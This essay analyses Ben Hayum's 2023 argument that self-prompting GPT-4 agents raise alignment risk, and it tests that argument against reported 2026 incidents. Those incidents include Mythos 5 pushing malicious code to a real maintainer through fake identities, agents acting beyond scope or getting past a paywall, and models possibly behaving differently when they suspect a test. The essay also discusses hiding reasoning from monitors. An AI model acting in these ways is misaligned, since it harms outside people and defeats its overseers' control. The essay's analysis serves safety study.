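# Ben Hayum's 2023 argument that self-prompting GPT-4 agents raise near-term alignment risk

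## What were self-prompting GPT-4 agents, and what led Hayum to write about them?

In spring 2023, Ben Hayum, a student organizer in Wisconsin, published an online post titled "Risks from GPT-4 Byproduct of Recursively Optimizing AIs". He argued that hobbyists were building weak autonomous agents out of GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, and that nobody was overseeing them. He expected the danger to grow with each stronger model that a company let the public use, even if the company never released the model's weights.

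A language model generates text in response to a prompt and does nothing between prompts. In 2023, programmers who sent GPT-4 a prompt got only text back. The model had no memory of the last exchange unless the next prompt repeated it, and it could not open a web page or save a file. The people who worried Hayum added the missing abilities with a modest amount of ordinary code. Their programs sent GPT-4 a prompt, used the output to write the next prompt or choose an action, and then repeated the process. Such a program is called a self-prompting agent, and the code around the model is called its wrapper, or scaffolding. Hayum used the term "recursively optimizing AI" for a self-prompting agent that gets better at pursuing its goal with every pass.

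To build a self-prompting agent, a hobbyist needed only a computer that could run a script and a key to OpenAI's API, a paid service that sends text to GPT-4 and returns its replies. OpenAI kept the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, private.

### How the loop works

BabyAGI is the easiest of these programs to follow. Its author, the Seattle investor Yohei Nakajima, first described the design in late March 2023 in *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*. GPT-4 wrote the article from his code, according to a note at the top. The program keeps a list of tasks and uses GPT-4 in three roles. The model first carries out the task at the front of the list. It is then given the result and proposes new tasks, which must not overlap with those already waiting. Finally, it is given the whole list and puts it in a better order.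 The program repeats these steps with the new first task.

One model plays all three roles, and only the prompt changes. LangChain is a toolkit for linking prompts together, and its developers made their own version of Nakajima's program. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* prints the prompt for the second role, which begins "You are an task creation AI" [sic] and then explains where the result came from. GPT-4 has no memory, so the wrapper stores the user's goal and the task list, and the model has access to them only when the wrapper includes them in a prompt. The wrapper repeats the goal in the prompts on every pass, which keeps the model working toward it.

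Suppose someone gives the program the goal "plan a Saturday picnic for six people" and the first task "list what we need to decide". The replies below are invented, but the steps are BabyAGI's.

| Pass | Role | What the program sends, besides the goal | What GPT-4 returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out | "List what we need to decide" | Place, food, shopping |
| 1 | Create | That result; an empty list | "Write a shopping list", "Write a menu", "Choose a place" |
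| 1 | Reorder | The three new tasks | Place first, then menu, then shopping list |
| 2 | Carry out | "Choose a place"; the result of pass 1 | A riverside park with tables but no barbecues |
| 2 | Create | That result; the two waiting tasks | "Find dishes that people can eat cold" |
| 2 | Reorder | The three waiting tasks | Cold dishes first, then menu, then shopping list |

After two passes, the program has finished two tasks and has three waiting. It has made six calls to GPT-4, three per task. The task about cold dishes came from an answer the model had just given, not from a person, and it will now shape the menu and the shopping.

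Thirty is a minimum, and it counts only the calls that generate text. The program also has to store its results and find the relevant ones later. In LangChain's version, a separate model converts each result into a list of 1,536 numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. The program then looks up the earlier results whose numbers are closest to those of the current task. Each conversion is another call, though a cheap one. If the first role uses tools, such as a web search, a single task can also take several calls to the main model.

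The developers describe the same three roles but differ on when the program stops. Nakajima's instructions for the published code, *babyagi*, describe an infinite loop. LangChain's version stops when the task list is empty or after a maximum number of passes, according to its *BabyAGI* documentation. The limit matters because the list may never empty. Each pass removes one task and adds however many the model proposes. If the model proposes two on average, a program that starts with one task has eleven waiting after ten passes and thirty calls to the model. The March 2023 article lists this risk under "system overload".

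A bare loop of this kind also does very little. In LangChain's simplest example, which runs without tools, the program makes a list of tasks but gets no concrete results from carrying them out. The picnic planner would have the same problem, because its riverside park would come from what GPT-4 learned in training and might not exist. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima's original did not act on its answers, and that other developers, including LangChain's, soon built versions that did.

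### What AutoGPT added

AutoGPT (originally spelled Auto-GPT) had such tools from early on. The program's April 2023 instructions, *Auto-GPT*, list internet searches, access to popular websites, file storage, and short-term and long-term memory. *Experimental attempt to make GPT4 fully autonomous*, an entry in the software company E2B's directory of agents, adds that the program could run Python files. GPT-4 still only produced text, but some of that text now named a command, which the wrapper ran before putting the result into the next prompt. A picnic planner built this way could look up parks, read the city's rules on barbecues and save the shopping list to disk. It could also write and run a small program, giving it access to nearly anything else a computer can do.

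For long-term memory, the program used Pinecone, a database service that matches numbers in the same way as in BabyAGI. It let the program store far more text than GPT-4 could read at once and load only the relevant parts.

By default, AutoGPT was less autonomous than its publicity suggested. Its instructions describe it as one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously", but they also tell the user to type "NEXT COMMAND" after each action to authorize the program to continue. Users could remove this check by adding one word when they started the program. The developers called this "continuous mode" and advised against it, warning that the program might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorise". A separate disclaimer made users responsible for whatever the program did.

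BabyAGI's documents also warn of risks but leave restraint to whoever runs the code. The March article proposes a "security and safety agent" to check the system's inputs and outputs, but only as a future improvement. Its section on worst cases includes the well-known thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources and destroys humanity. So at least some of the builders Hayum had in mind were aware of the risks, though an article that GPT-4 wrote is weak evidence of what Nakajima himself thought.

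Cost was a more immediate limit. OpenAI charged for every call, and AutoGPT's developers estimated that a full day of work on the program could cost as much as $20. They also offered a mode that ran entirely on GPT-3.5, the older model, for people who had no access to GPT-4. That option shows that someone could change the model without replacing the wrapper around it.

### March and April 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on March 14, 2023, in a statement that Willison (2023) excerpted on his weblog the same day. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit with early access, had already run the model in a loop as a safety test, according to an OpenAI account that Clark (2023) quoted two days later in *GPT4*, a message to an online discussion group. To simulate an agent acting in the world, the center used a simple loop that let GPT-4 execute code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies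 of itself. At the end of March, software that ran GPT-4 in this way became available to the public as a free download.

Toran Bruce Richards, who uploaded AutoGPT on March 30, ran an Edinburgh company called Significant Gravitas, which sought to apply video game techniques to other fields. Nakajima, a partner at the venture firm Untapped Capital, told Kahn that he was primarily an investor, was new to GitHub (the site where programmers publish and copy code) and was surprised to see developers running his program. He had noticed people using ChatGPT as a startup "co-founder" and following its instructions. On a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, he recalled asking himself, "Could you just remove the person from that equation?" He set out to prototype an autonomous startup founder over a weekend, then gave it the goal of making the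 world a better place, and began to think he had something more general. A friend who saw his post about the prototype came up with the name BabyAGI. Kahn pointed out that BabyAGI was not AGI, or artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could match people in every area.

Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* dates Nakajima's release of the code to April 2. Both projects then spread very fast, especially AutoGPT, which passed 100,000 stars on GitHub on April 21, about three weeks after its release. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* noted that this was more than Node.js or Kubernetes had, both standard tools in the software industry, and put BabyAGI at 12,000. A star is roughly a public bookmark, so it measures curiosity better than use, and the same article said it was unclear how useful the agents were for real tasks.

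Nakajima moved the original BabyAGI to an archive in September 2024, according to the project's description in Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* listing. AutoGPT grew into a platform where people build and run their own agents, and it had about 178,000 stars in Ecosyste.ms' *AutoGPT* listing.

### Hayum and the post

Hayum took up the subject as an organizer of the Wisconsin AI Safety Initiative, a student group in Madison that began the same spring. The group says it aims to help students understand the risks of increasingly capable AI, gain technical skills and move into careers that address those risks. It was still active after the excitement over AutoGPT faded. UW–Madison's *Researchers, policymakers gather to decode the future of AI* describes a later symposium, hosted by the group and the university's computing school, that drew more than 150 students, researchers and policymakers.

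Hayum described the post as a quick reaction. At midnight he had seen some examples of self-prompting agents on Twitter that, he wrote, "freaked me out a little". Three days later he had written the post, with comments from two fellow organizers. He wanted to start a conversation about a subject that nobody seemed to be discussing, at least from his "perhaps secluded" vantage point. He said he did not expect to have the best diagnosis or remedies.

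Hayum submitted the text to the EA Forum and LessWrong. The EA Forum is the discussion board of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. LessWrong is a related forum whose members have long been interested in the dangers of advanced AI. It was his first post on either site, so moderators had to approve it on both. The EA Forum's moderators did so almost at once. LessWrong's took longer, and while he waited, an EA Forum reader wondered whether he had deleted the LessWrong copy. The EA Forum version appears to date from early April 2023, since it discusses AutoGPT's author and AutoGPT had been public only since March 30. The wording is the same in both versions. After publication, he added a note near the top about how weak he thought the existing agents were, and he softened some remarks after a LessWrong commenter suggested a kinder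 tone.

The body of the post never names AutoGPT or BabyAGI. It refers to AutoGPT's developer by an online handle, Significant Gravitas, and presents most of its evidence as screenshots of tweets and of the three projects then rising fastest on GitHub. It does name Jarvis, which Hayum credits to Andrej Karpathy, a researcher at OpenAI. Nothing in the wording shows that Hayum had BabyAGI in mind, so Nakajima's program illustrates how such agents worked but isn't part of his evidence.

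Hayum opened with two other cases. One was a failed version of a program meant to write and run its own code. The other was a program whose goal was to get better at coding plugins, the add-ons that connect a model to outside services. Along the way, it had written itself a general-purpose plugin for sending web requests. Hayum most wanted people in AI safety to stop and look at this second example.

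## Why did Hayum think a fixed model could become dangerous inside a program?

Hayum never suggested that GPT-4 was improving itself. Its weights stayed the same however people used it. His worry was about what people could build around it. He didn't number his reasoning, but it comes down to seven steps:

1. GPT-4's weights do not change, but a program that calls the model again and again can get better at pursuing a goal.
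2. Such a program acts as an agent, because it chooses its own next steps toward the goal.
3. Agents tend to adopt instrumental goals, such as gaining power.
4. Anyone with access to the API and some technical skill can build one.
5. Some of those people will be careless.
6. Each stronger model that a company opens to the public makes the same program more dangerous.
7. Aligning the leading models, which means getting them to act as their developers intend, is therefore not enough.

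Hayum's argument depends mostly on the step about instrumental goals. Without it, the main risk to a careless hobbyist running a self-prompting agent would be high charges from OpenAI. An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. Hayum relied on an older idea called instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different terminal goals would have reason to seek the same few things, such as tools, money and access.

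### Three meanings of "recursive"

Hayum wrote that the programs could "recursively self-improve", which might mean any of three things.

A program can repeat a task, as BabyAGI does. Each pass can use earlier results, so the work may improve even though the program stays the same, but mistakes also carry over. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never repairs an error, the chance of 20 correct steps in a row is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A stronger model might get each step right 99% of the time, which would raise the chance to about 82% with no change to the program. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so these numbers only illustrate why long runs go wrong and why a better model helps so much.

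A program can also add to its own code or tools. If GPT-4 writes a working tool and the wrapper saves it, the program gains a lasting new ability, even though the model that decides when to use the tool is no more capable than before.

Improving the underlying model, by contrast, means changing its weights or training a successor. An intelligence explosion, in which each AI system builds a better one at increasing speed, would normally involve this kind of improvement. The hobbyists could not improve GPT-4 this way because they did not have its weights.

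Early readers told Hayum that he might be misleading people about how intelligent and dangerous the programs were. He then added a note to the post saying he did not expect them to cause an intelligence explosion. He still called them "very weak and early agentic AGI", arguing that the language models gave them some general intelligence and that pursuing terminal goals would probably lead them to seek power. He did not expect them to discover anything that a model couldn't piece together from the internet, but he thought the internet gave them plenty to strategize with.

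The edit makes the argument more modest and easier to test, because the danger no longer depends on runaway growth. But Hayum's statement that nobody could guarantee there was no danger is weak, since the same is true of a web browser. He made a much stronger claim when he wrote that "the danger only goes up" with every more advanced model.

### The two examples

Hayum's first example came from Harris Rothaermel, whose agents recursed endlessly and went off track. Hayum took this as evidence that the programs did not work. He found some comfort in that, and in Karpathy's remark that GPT models are unaware of their own limits and can go off track after one unlucky output, but he did not expect the comfort to last. He argued that a working version could quickly write and run influential code with little oversight, and he would be "pretty shocked" if nobody could get one to work with GPT-4.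 The example therefore supports a prediction about later programs but is weak evidence about how dangerous the existing ones were.

In the second example, a program wrote itself a plugin for web requests. Hayum interpreted better coding plugins as the program's terminal goal and the web plugin as an attempt to gain power and capability in pursuit of that goal.

An ordinary explanation fits at least as well. The program's job was to write plugins, and a human programmer with that job might well also start with a general tool for web requests, since so many other plugins need one. The behavior would be power-seeking in a worrying sense only if the program took more than the job required, took it without permission, or resisted losing it, and Hayum describes none of these. His description also covers only one program, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents with unrelated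 goals have in common.

Hayum still had a point about the tool's effect. Whatever led the program to write it, a program that can send any web request can reach far more outside systems than one that can't, and nobody had to approve the change.

### Carelessness and misuse

Hayum worried mostly about negligence. He wrote that some builders just wanted to make "cool AI" and that others had not engaged with the arguments about risk. His example was AutoGPT's developer, who had written about empathizing with AGI. Hayum thought that treating models as people explained why the developer felt no need to think about safety. This conclusion was hasty, because AutoGPT came with its own warnings and an approval step that was on by default. A stronger argument is that if one builder in a thousand is careless, ten thousand builders will include about ten careless ones.

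Hayum said very little about people who would use an agent to do harm on purpose, apart from a remark about fine-tuning released weights "into being evil". This omission is odd because a person who deliberately misuses an agent supplies the harmful goal, so the risk doesn't depend on the step about instrumental goals. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike later found four hacking groups that had used Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight models in attacks in 2026, according to a summary of a WIRED story in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). The groups often got past the models' safeguards by presenting the work as authorized security testing.

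### Do agents seek power?

In the weak version of instrumental convergence, an agent acquires access, money or tools when its task requires them. In the strong version, it gathers more power than the task requires and protects that power from the people in charge.

Tests for sabotage are relevant to the strong version, since an agent that wanted to keep its power would have a reason to undermine research on controlling it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describe such tests in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They ran four models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, including Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5, both from 2025, and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In later tests, UK AISI found that two newer Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, did not attempt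 sabotage spontaneously either. However, Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6, and the institute could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they recognized a test.

Much more evidence supports the weak version. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, set out to publish a malicious software package. To do that it needed an email address, which required a phone number, which required money. It looked for payment credentials and cryptocurrency without success, then found a free email service instead. These steps are a clear example of a chain of instrumental goals, but Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task, either in this incident or in three others it reported alongside it.

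### The July 2026 test

UK AISI observed the most serious behavior in its own test, described in its *Incident Report*. The institute ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, asking agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the conditions and counts nine such runs among the 43 with Mythos 5.

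In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. UK AISI had given the agent internet access, so it did not break out of its test environment.

The model's instructions neither called for deception nor prohibited it, and some of them were faulty. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that the faulty instructions wrongly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with this mistake. UK AISI did not consider the mistake a full explanation, because the agent also acted this way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

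Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated further in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by changing the information given to the model. In such agents, as in BabyAGI, the model receives only the information about its task that the program gives it. On long tasks, the program replaces the growing record of the work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, simulating responses from the outside world so that its actions had no real effect. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

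With about four additions, the model's output usually described an attack as harmful and out of scope. With all 16, the model still continued attacking in every sample. Adding a section prohibiting attacks reduced this to 3 of 25 samples, so the prohibition worked far better than facts about who would get hurt.

This supports Hayum's argument better than anything in his post. The model had the same weights in both conditions, but it answered a question correctly and acted against that answer in the middle of a long task. Someone who judged the model only by its answers would have missed the problem.

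Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also replayed the run. When replayed from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, but only 13% of the time after Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edited transcript showed that it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggested a kind of "momentum" as an explanation. That would fit the institute's result, because its researchers added their information when the model was already about to submit the code.

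UK AISI thinks the agent was trying to complete its task rather than seek power. Järviniemi and colleagues agree that this is the likely motive, though they say it is hard to analyze. They found that the model made bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated, but they found no clearly invalid arguments that the maintainer was real. For example, the model often took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers have one. The behavior closest to gathering power for later appears in UK AISI's account. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

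All of these were hacking exercises, so the models had been told to gain access. Hayum's claim also covered agents with harmless goals, and there is less evidence for that part. Anthropic had already reported in its system card for Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. In a case that Axios reported and Bot Mutiny summarizes, Claude was working on an internal statistics project at Anthropic when it got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia, without anyone asking it to. This is closer to what Hayum feared than the web plugin was, because the agent gained access that nobody had given it. Still, Anthropic considers behavior like that in its four hacking incidents unlikely in ordinary use.

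### Does a stronger model make the same program more dangerous?

Järviniemi and colleagues also came close to testing this step directly. They wrote 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them in much the same setup. Opus 4.8 came out before Mythos 5, and the other three Anthropic models came out after it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it held back |
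|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

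OpenAI's models follow the pattern Hayum expected. Anthropic's follow it up to Mythos 5, and then the rate falls almost to zero. The fall may overstate the improvement in alignment, because the newer models suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the fall came from better alignment and how much from this suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning included statements that the results it was getting were fabricated. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than it seems, because obstacles held the model back more than any concern about harm.

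A stronger model can do more damage if it tries, but its training affects how often it tries, so the claim that "the danger only goes up" is too simple.

This also weakens Hayum's conclusion that aligning the leading models is not enough. A self-prompting agent gets its decisions from the model, so a model that behaved well on long tasks would make a hobbyist's agent safer even if nobody checked the hobbyist's code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given, which is broad enough to include good behavior on long tasks. Hayum's conclusion is more convincing if alignment only means good behavior in conversation. It also holds when a program splits a harmful job into requests that each look harmless, because the model is never given the whole job.

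### Were the laboratories the careful party?

Hayum contrasted "random people on the internet" with the big laboratories, which seemed to him at least committed to safety and had policies to support it. But the laboratories and their testers were responsible for the best-documented incidents of 2026.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents, spanning seven runs, in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left it open. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one incident from January. In July, the company treated the cases as closer to operational failures and accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought their reasoning was biased toward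 that belief, despite considerable evidence against it. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's August technical report on a hacking incident that involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI's notices about two further incidents in September. They also cite cases at Meta and Google.

One reason for the pattern is that laboratories and their testers run the strongest models for many hours with the safeguards off, while a hobbyist with an API key normally gets the filtered version. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released for general use, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. UK AISI similarly concluded from its own test that harm can come from capable agents in internal research, a risk Hayum's argument left out, as well as from people who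 misuse public models.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Hayum, because laboratories are also better placed to find their failures. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, notified the affected organizations and agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate. Hobbyists who leave agents running overnight are unlikely to do any of that, so similar incidents involving their agents could easily go unrecorded.

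## How did commenters and other writers respond in 2023, and who was right about the agents?

Hayum had asked readers to correct him, but most of the few who commented agreed with him. One EA Forum reader stated his argument more precisely than he had, writing that the worry was less that GPT-4 would produce an AI able to threaten humanity than that the next models would, if companies gave the public the same access to them. Hayum accepted the summary and asked for feedback on the technical side of the danger. The reader had no technical background and wished him better luck on LessWrong.

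On LessWrong, a commenter objected to Hayum's remarks about AutoGPT's developer. The commenter wrote that treating AI systems as humanlike was not completely wrong, at least compared with how alien some other designs could have been. Hayum softened his tone. The objection has some merit, since language models learn from human writing and comparisons with people often predict what they will produce. But this likeness to people doesn't make a model safe, which was Hayum's concern.

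The most useful question came from a reader, who asked whether the programs were improving "out", by adding abilities, or "in", by shortening their code or fixing their bugs. The web plugin that alarmed Hayum was an outward improvement. Inward improvement can also be risky, because a program that makes fewer mistakes can run for longer without help.

Another commenter had been building autonomous GPT-4 agents, including self-improving ones, and invited arguments for stopping. Hayum had hoped to reach people like this. He replied that he couldn't convince the commenter either way and suggested reading the note he had added to the post. That note mostly explains how weak he thought the agents were, so it was an odd suggestion for someone asking for reasons to stop.

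### Herd's fear and hope

Seth Herd, who approached AI from cognitive psychology and neuroscience, published a list of ten predictions on LessWrong in April 2023, titled *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*. An "agentized LLM" is a large language model run as a self-prompting agent. Herd was at least as alarmed as Hayum and expected the internet to be full of these agents within a year, but also thought they might make alignment much easier.

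The hope rested on the wrapper, because a self-prompting agent takes its goal and writes its plans in English, which a person, or a second program looking for signs of deception, can read. Herd's main point was that if the easiest way to build more capable AI is also the easiest to align, developers will probably do the alignment work. Herd did not think this solved everything, because an agent can misinterpret its goal or lose track of it among the subgoals it creates. Herd warned against "reducing suffering" as a top-level goal, and a commenter explained that an agent could achieve it by painlessly reducing the human population to zero.

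Other commenters questioned whether the idea was new. One wrote that Herd's post greatly overestimated alignment researchers' failure to foresee such agents. Another had thought the idea obvious and kept quiet to avoid speeding up its development. Herd conceded that people had foreseen agents and how easy they would be to build, but maintained that they had missed how much else a wrapper could add to a model's abilities and how much the agents might help with alignment. The exchange also weakens Hayum's impression that nobody was talking about the subject; some of the people who knew most had chosen not to discuss it in public.

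A more serious objection was that the English might not reflect what the model was doing. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a long calculation that nobody can easily read. One commenter expected a growing mismatch between the printed reasoning and the calculation behind it. Others discussed whether a model might write its plans in code. A simple code like Base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and symbols, is easy to detect and seemed to make the models of the time less capable. Hiding a message inside ordinary English would be harder to detect, but also much harder for the model. Herd agreed that the printed text was not fully trustworthy but still thought it a big help.

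The 2026 investigation of Mythos 5 supports both sides. The model's written reasoning helped researchers understand its attack afterward, but what it wrote about the harm was a poor indicator of its actions.

Herd proposed a far more drastic remedy than anything Hayum wanted. Herd argued that defenders would have to stop every world-ending attack while an attacker needed only one success, so the world would need very strong monitoring, "including breaking all encryption". Critics replied that this would break the internet without solving the problem, and one pointed out that defenders usually have the advantage in cryptography. Another commenter thought other solutions were possible and linked to Hayum's post for some early ideas. Herd was uncomfortable with how totalitarian the encryption proposal was and said it was only an idea to discuss.

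### ChaosGPT

Within days of AutoGPT's release, someone had given it the goal of destroying humanity and creating chaos. This version, called ChaosGPT, made no progress, and a commenter who watched a video of it saw it meander around its goal. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2*, published that month, likewise reported that AutoGPT and similar agents struggled to plan far ahead and repeated their mistakes.

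ChaosGPT was still an early example of deliberate misuse, which Hayum had barely discussed. One of Herd's commenters had been imagining complicated ways an AI might deceive its developers, and felt foolish for not considering that somebody might simply ask a later model to destroy the world.

Some commenters wanted ChaosGPT's author prosecuted. One of them thought existing law already covered the case, because someone who rolls a boulder down a hill is liable for the danger and software should be no different. Another commenter argued that the goal hardly mattered, because a powerful agent told to make cookies would be just as dangerous if it sought resources along the way. That is true only if the strong form of instrumental convergence holds. If it doesn't, it matters a great deal who chooses the goal, and ChaosGPT is a better warning than Hayum's web plugin.

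There was also a case for welcoming such failures, because if people were going to turn language models into agents anyway, it was better to start with weak models, whose mistakes would be small enough to learn from. One commenter hoped that an early accident would frighten governments into acting before a stronger agent could do irreversible harm. Restricting access, as Hayum preferred, would have delayed both the danger and the chance to learn from these early failures.

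### The case that language agents reduce risk

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, developed the optimistic view much further than Herd. They set aside deliberate misuse and considered only the chance that humanity loses control of an artificial general intelligence. For a starting estimate they used the work of another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, who broke the risk into six claims. They took only the last four, because they were asking how likely a catastrophe is if people do develop such a system. Each claim is conditional on the ones before it:

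| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than similar systems that might seek power | 0.40 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

These probabilities multiply to about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought that language agents, their name for self-prompting agents, should cut that figure about tenfold. They expected large reductions in the first and third probabilities and a moderate one in the second. For example, lowering those three to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.50 would bring the product to just under 1%.

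Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reasoned from older systems that learned goals through rewards. In one experiment, researchers wanted a robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the brick over instead. In another, an agent learned to collect shields because they protected it from monsters, then went on collecting them in a world with no monsters. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini worried that an agent could similarly start by seeking power as a means to other goals and come to want it for its own sake.

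They argued that a language agent avoids these problems because its wrapper stores its goals, beliefs and plans as separate pieces of English, so nobody has to translate the goal into a reward, and the program can keep means separate from ends. Their main example was a simulated town where each character's goals and memories were text. One character began the day intending to run for local office, and by evening the whole town was discussing his chances.

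One reader doubted that advanced AI would take the form of language agents. Kirk-Giannini replied that the argument required only that some ways of building language agents were safer, even if others were not. That reply is reasonable, but it changes the argument from a prediction about risk to advice about design.

Later training methods created a bigger problem. Developers now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to make it better at long tasks. The goal in the wrapper is still in English, but the model that interprets it has learned from rewards, so a failure like the flipped brick could happen again in another form. A model might learn to finish tasks by almost any means, even when the wrapper's instruction is sensible. Mythos 5's behavior in July 2026 fits that description, although nobody has shown that its training caused it.

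### Would a better wrapper have been enough?

The longest argument in Herd's thread was about why the agents of 2023 worked so badly. Herd expected better wrappers to make GPT-4 far more capable. A skeptic replied that a model able to act effectively in the world should need only a minimal wrapper, and that no wrapper, however clever, would give that ability to a model that lacked it. The skeptic therefore took AutoGPT's failure as evidence against the whole approach, but joked about having to "eat so much crow" if a very simple trick made it work the next month.

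Hayum's position was closer to Herd's, since he expected somebody to get such a program working with GPT-4.

Early users had reason to be disappointed. In Fortune, Kahn wrote that BabyAGI could plan and run a campaign to gain Twitter followers, or create and run a content marketing business. But a commenter who spent several days with BabyAGI and AutoGPT found it hard to get useful work from either, even on tasks that seemed to suit a language model, such as writing chapters from an outline. The commenter realized that a person in an ordinary chat constantly corrects the model and asks it to try again, whereas the agents ran without those corrections.

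Another commenter, who had used ChatGPT to run Dungeons & Dragons games, blamed the wrapper. With no added memory, the game worked until the model forgot what had happened. A summary of the story so far helped, and using a second copy of the model to continually trim the record to the important parts seemed likely to help more. AutoGPT, by contrast, added up to 2,500 tokens of loosely related old text to the prompt under the words "Permanent memory". The commenter suspected that this made the program more erratic, because irrelevant memories could obscure the task.

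Both sides were in effect arguing about how often an agent makes a mistake it doesn't repair. A wrapper can help by catching mistakes, so the table below adds one to the earlier calculation for models that get 95% or 99% of their steps right. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that one unrepaired mistake ruins the task.

| Agent | Steps right after repairs | Chance of completing 20 steps | Length at which it succeeds half the time |
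|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 95% | 36% | 14 steps |
| Weaker model, wrapper repairs half its mistakes | 97.5% | 60% | 27 steps |
| Stronger model | 99% | 82% | 69 steps |
| Stronger model, wrapper repairs half its mistakes | 99.5% | 90% | 138 steps |

If *p* is the chance of getting a step right, the last column is ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can handle, whether the improvement comes from the model or the wrapper. In this simple model, weak and strong agents fail in the same way, but strong agents get further before they do. This weakens the skeptic's argument that the approach was a dead end because GPT-4 was failing in the same way that GPT-2 or GPT-3 would have.

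Real agents probably did worse than the table suggests, because their mistakes were not independent. A bad result became part of the next prompt and made another bad result more likely. A wrapper that prompts GPT-4 to check its own work may also miss the mistakes GPT-4 tends to make.

A summer 2023 project, mentored by Jeffrey Ladish at an AI safety research program, shows how hard it was to separate the two causes. The researcher connected GPT-4 to a computer terminal, gave it practice hacking challenges and approved every command before it ran. It solved two of the seven easy challenges it tried, neither reliably. Some failures came from the model, which made basic errors and gave up on workable approaches. At that stage, though, most came from bugs and limits in the wrapper. The researcher still expected stronger models to arrive before anyone built a wrapper good enough to make GPT-4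 a competent hacker, and predicted in April 2024 that effective, reliable agents would probably exist by 2026.

GPT-4 did better when the job was narrow and the tools suited the job. A commenter in Herd's thread described an agent that could search the internet, run code and operate a robotic chemistry laboratory, and had synthesized chemicals on request. So Hayum was right that people could get GPT-4 to work inside a loop, but they did not get a reliable general-purpose agent that could work unsupervised.

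### What made the agents better

One participant in Herd's thread predicted that AutoGPT would work much better with a model trained for that use, just as ChatGPT was a better chatbot than the model it came from. A reply seven months later said that this had proved correct, and that developers could use the output of a model in an elaborate wrapper to train another model to do the same things without the wrapper.

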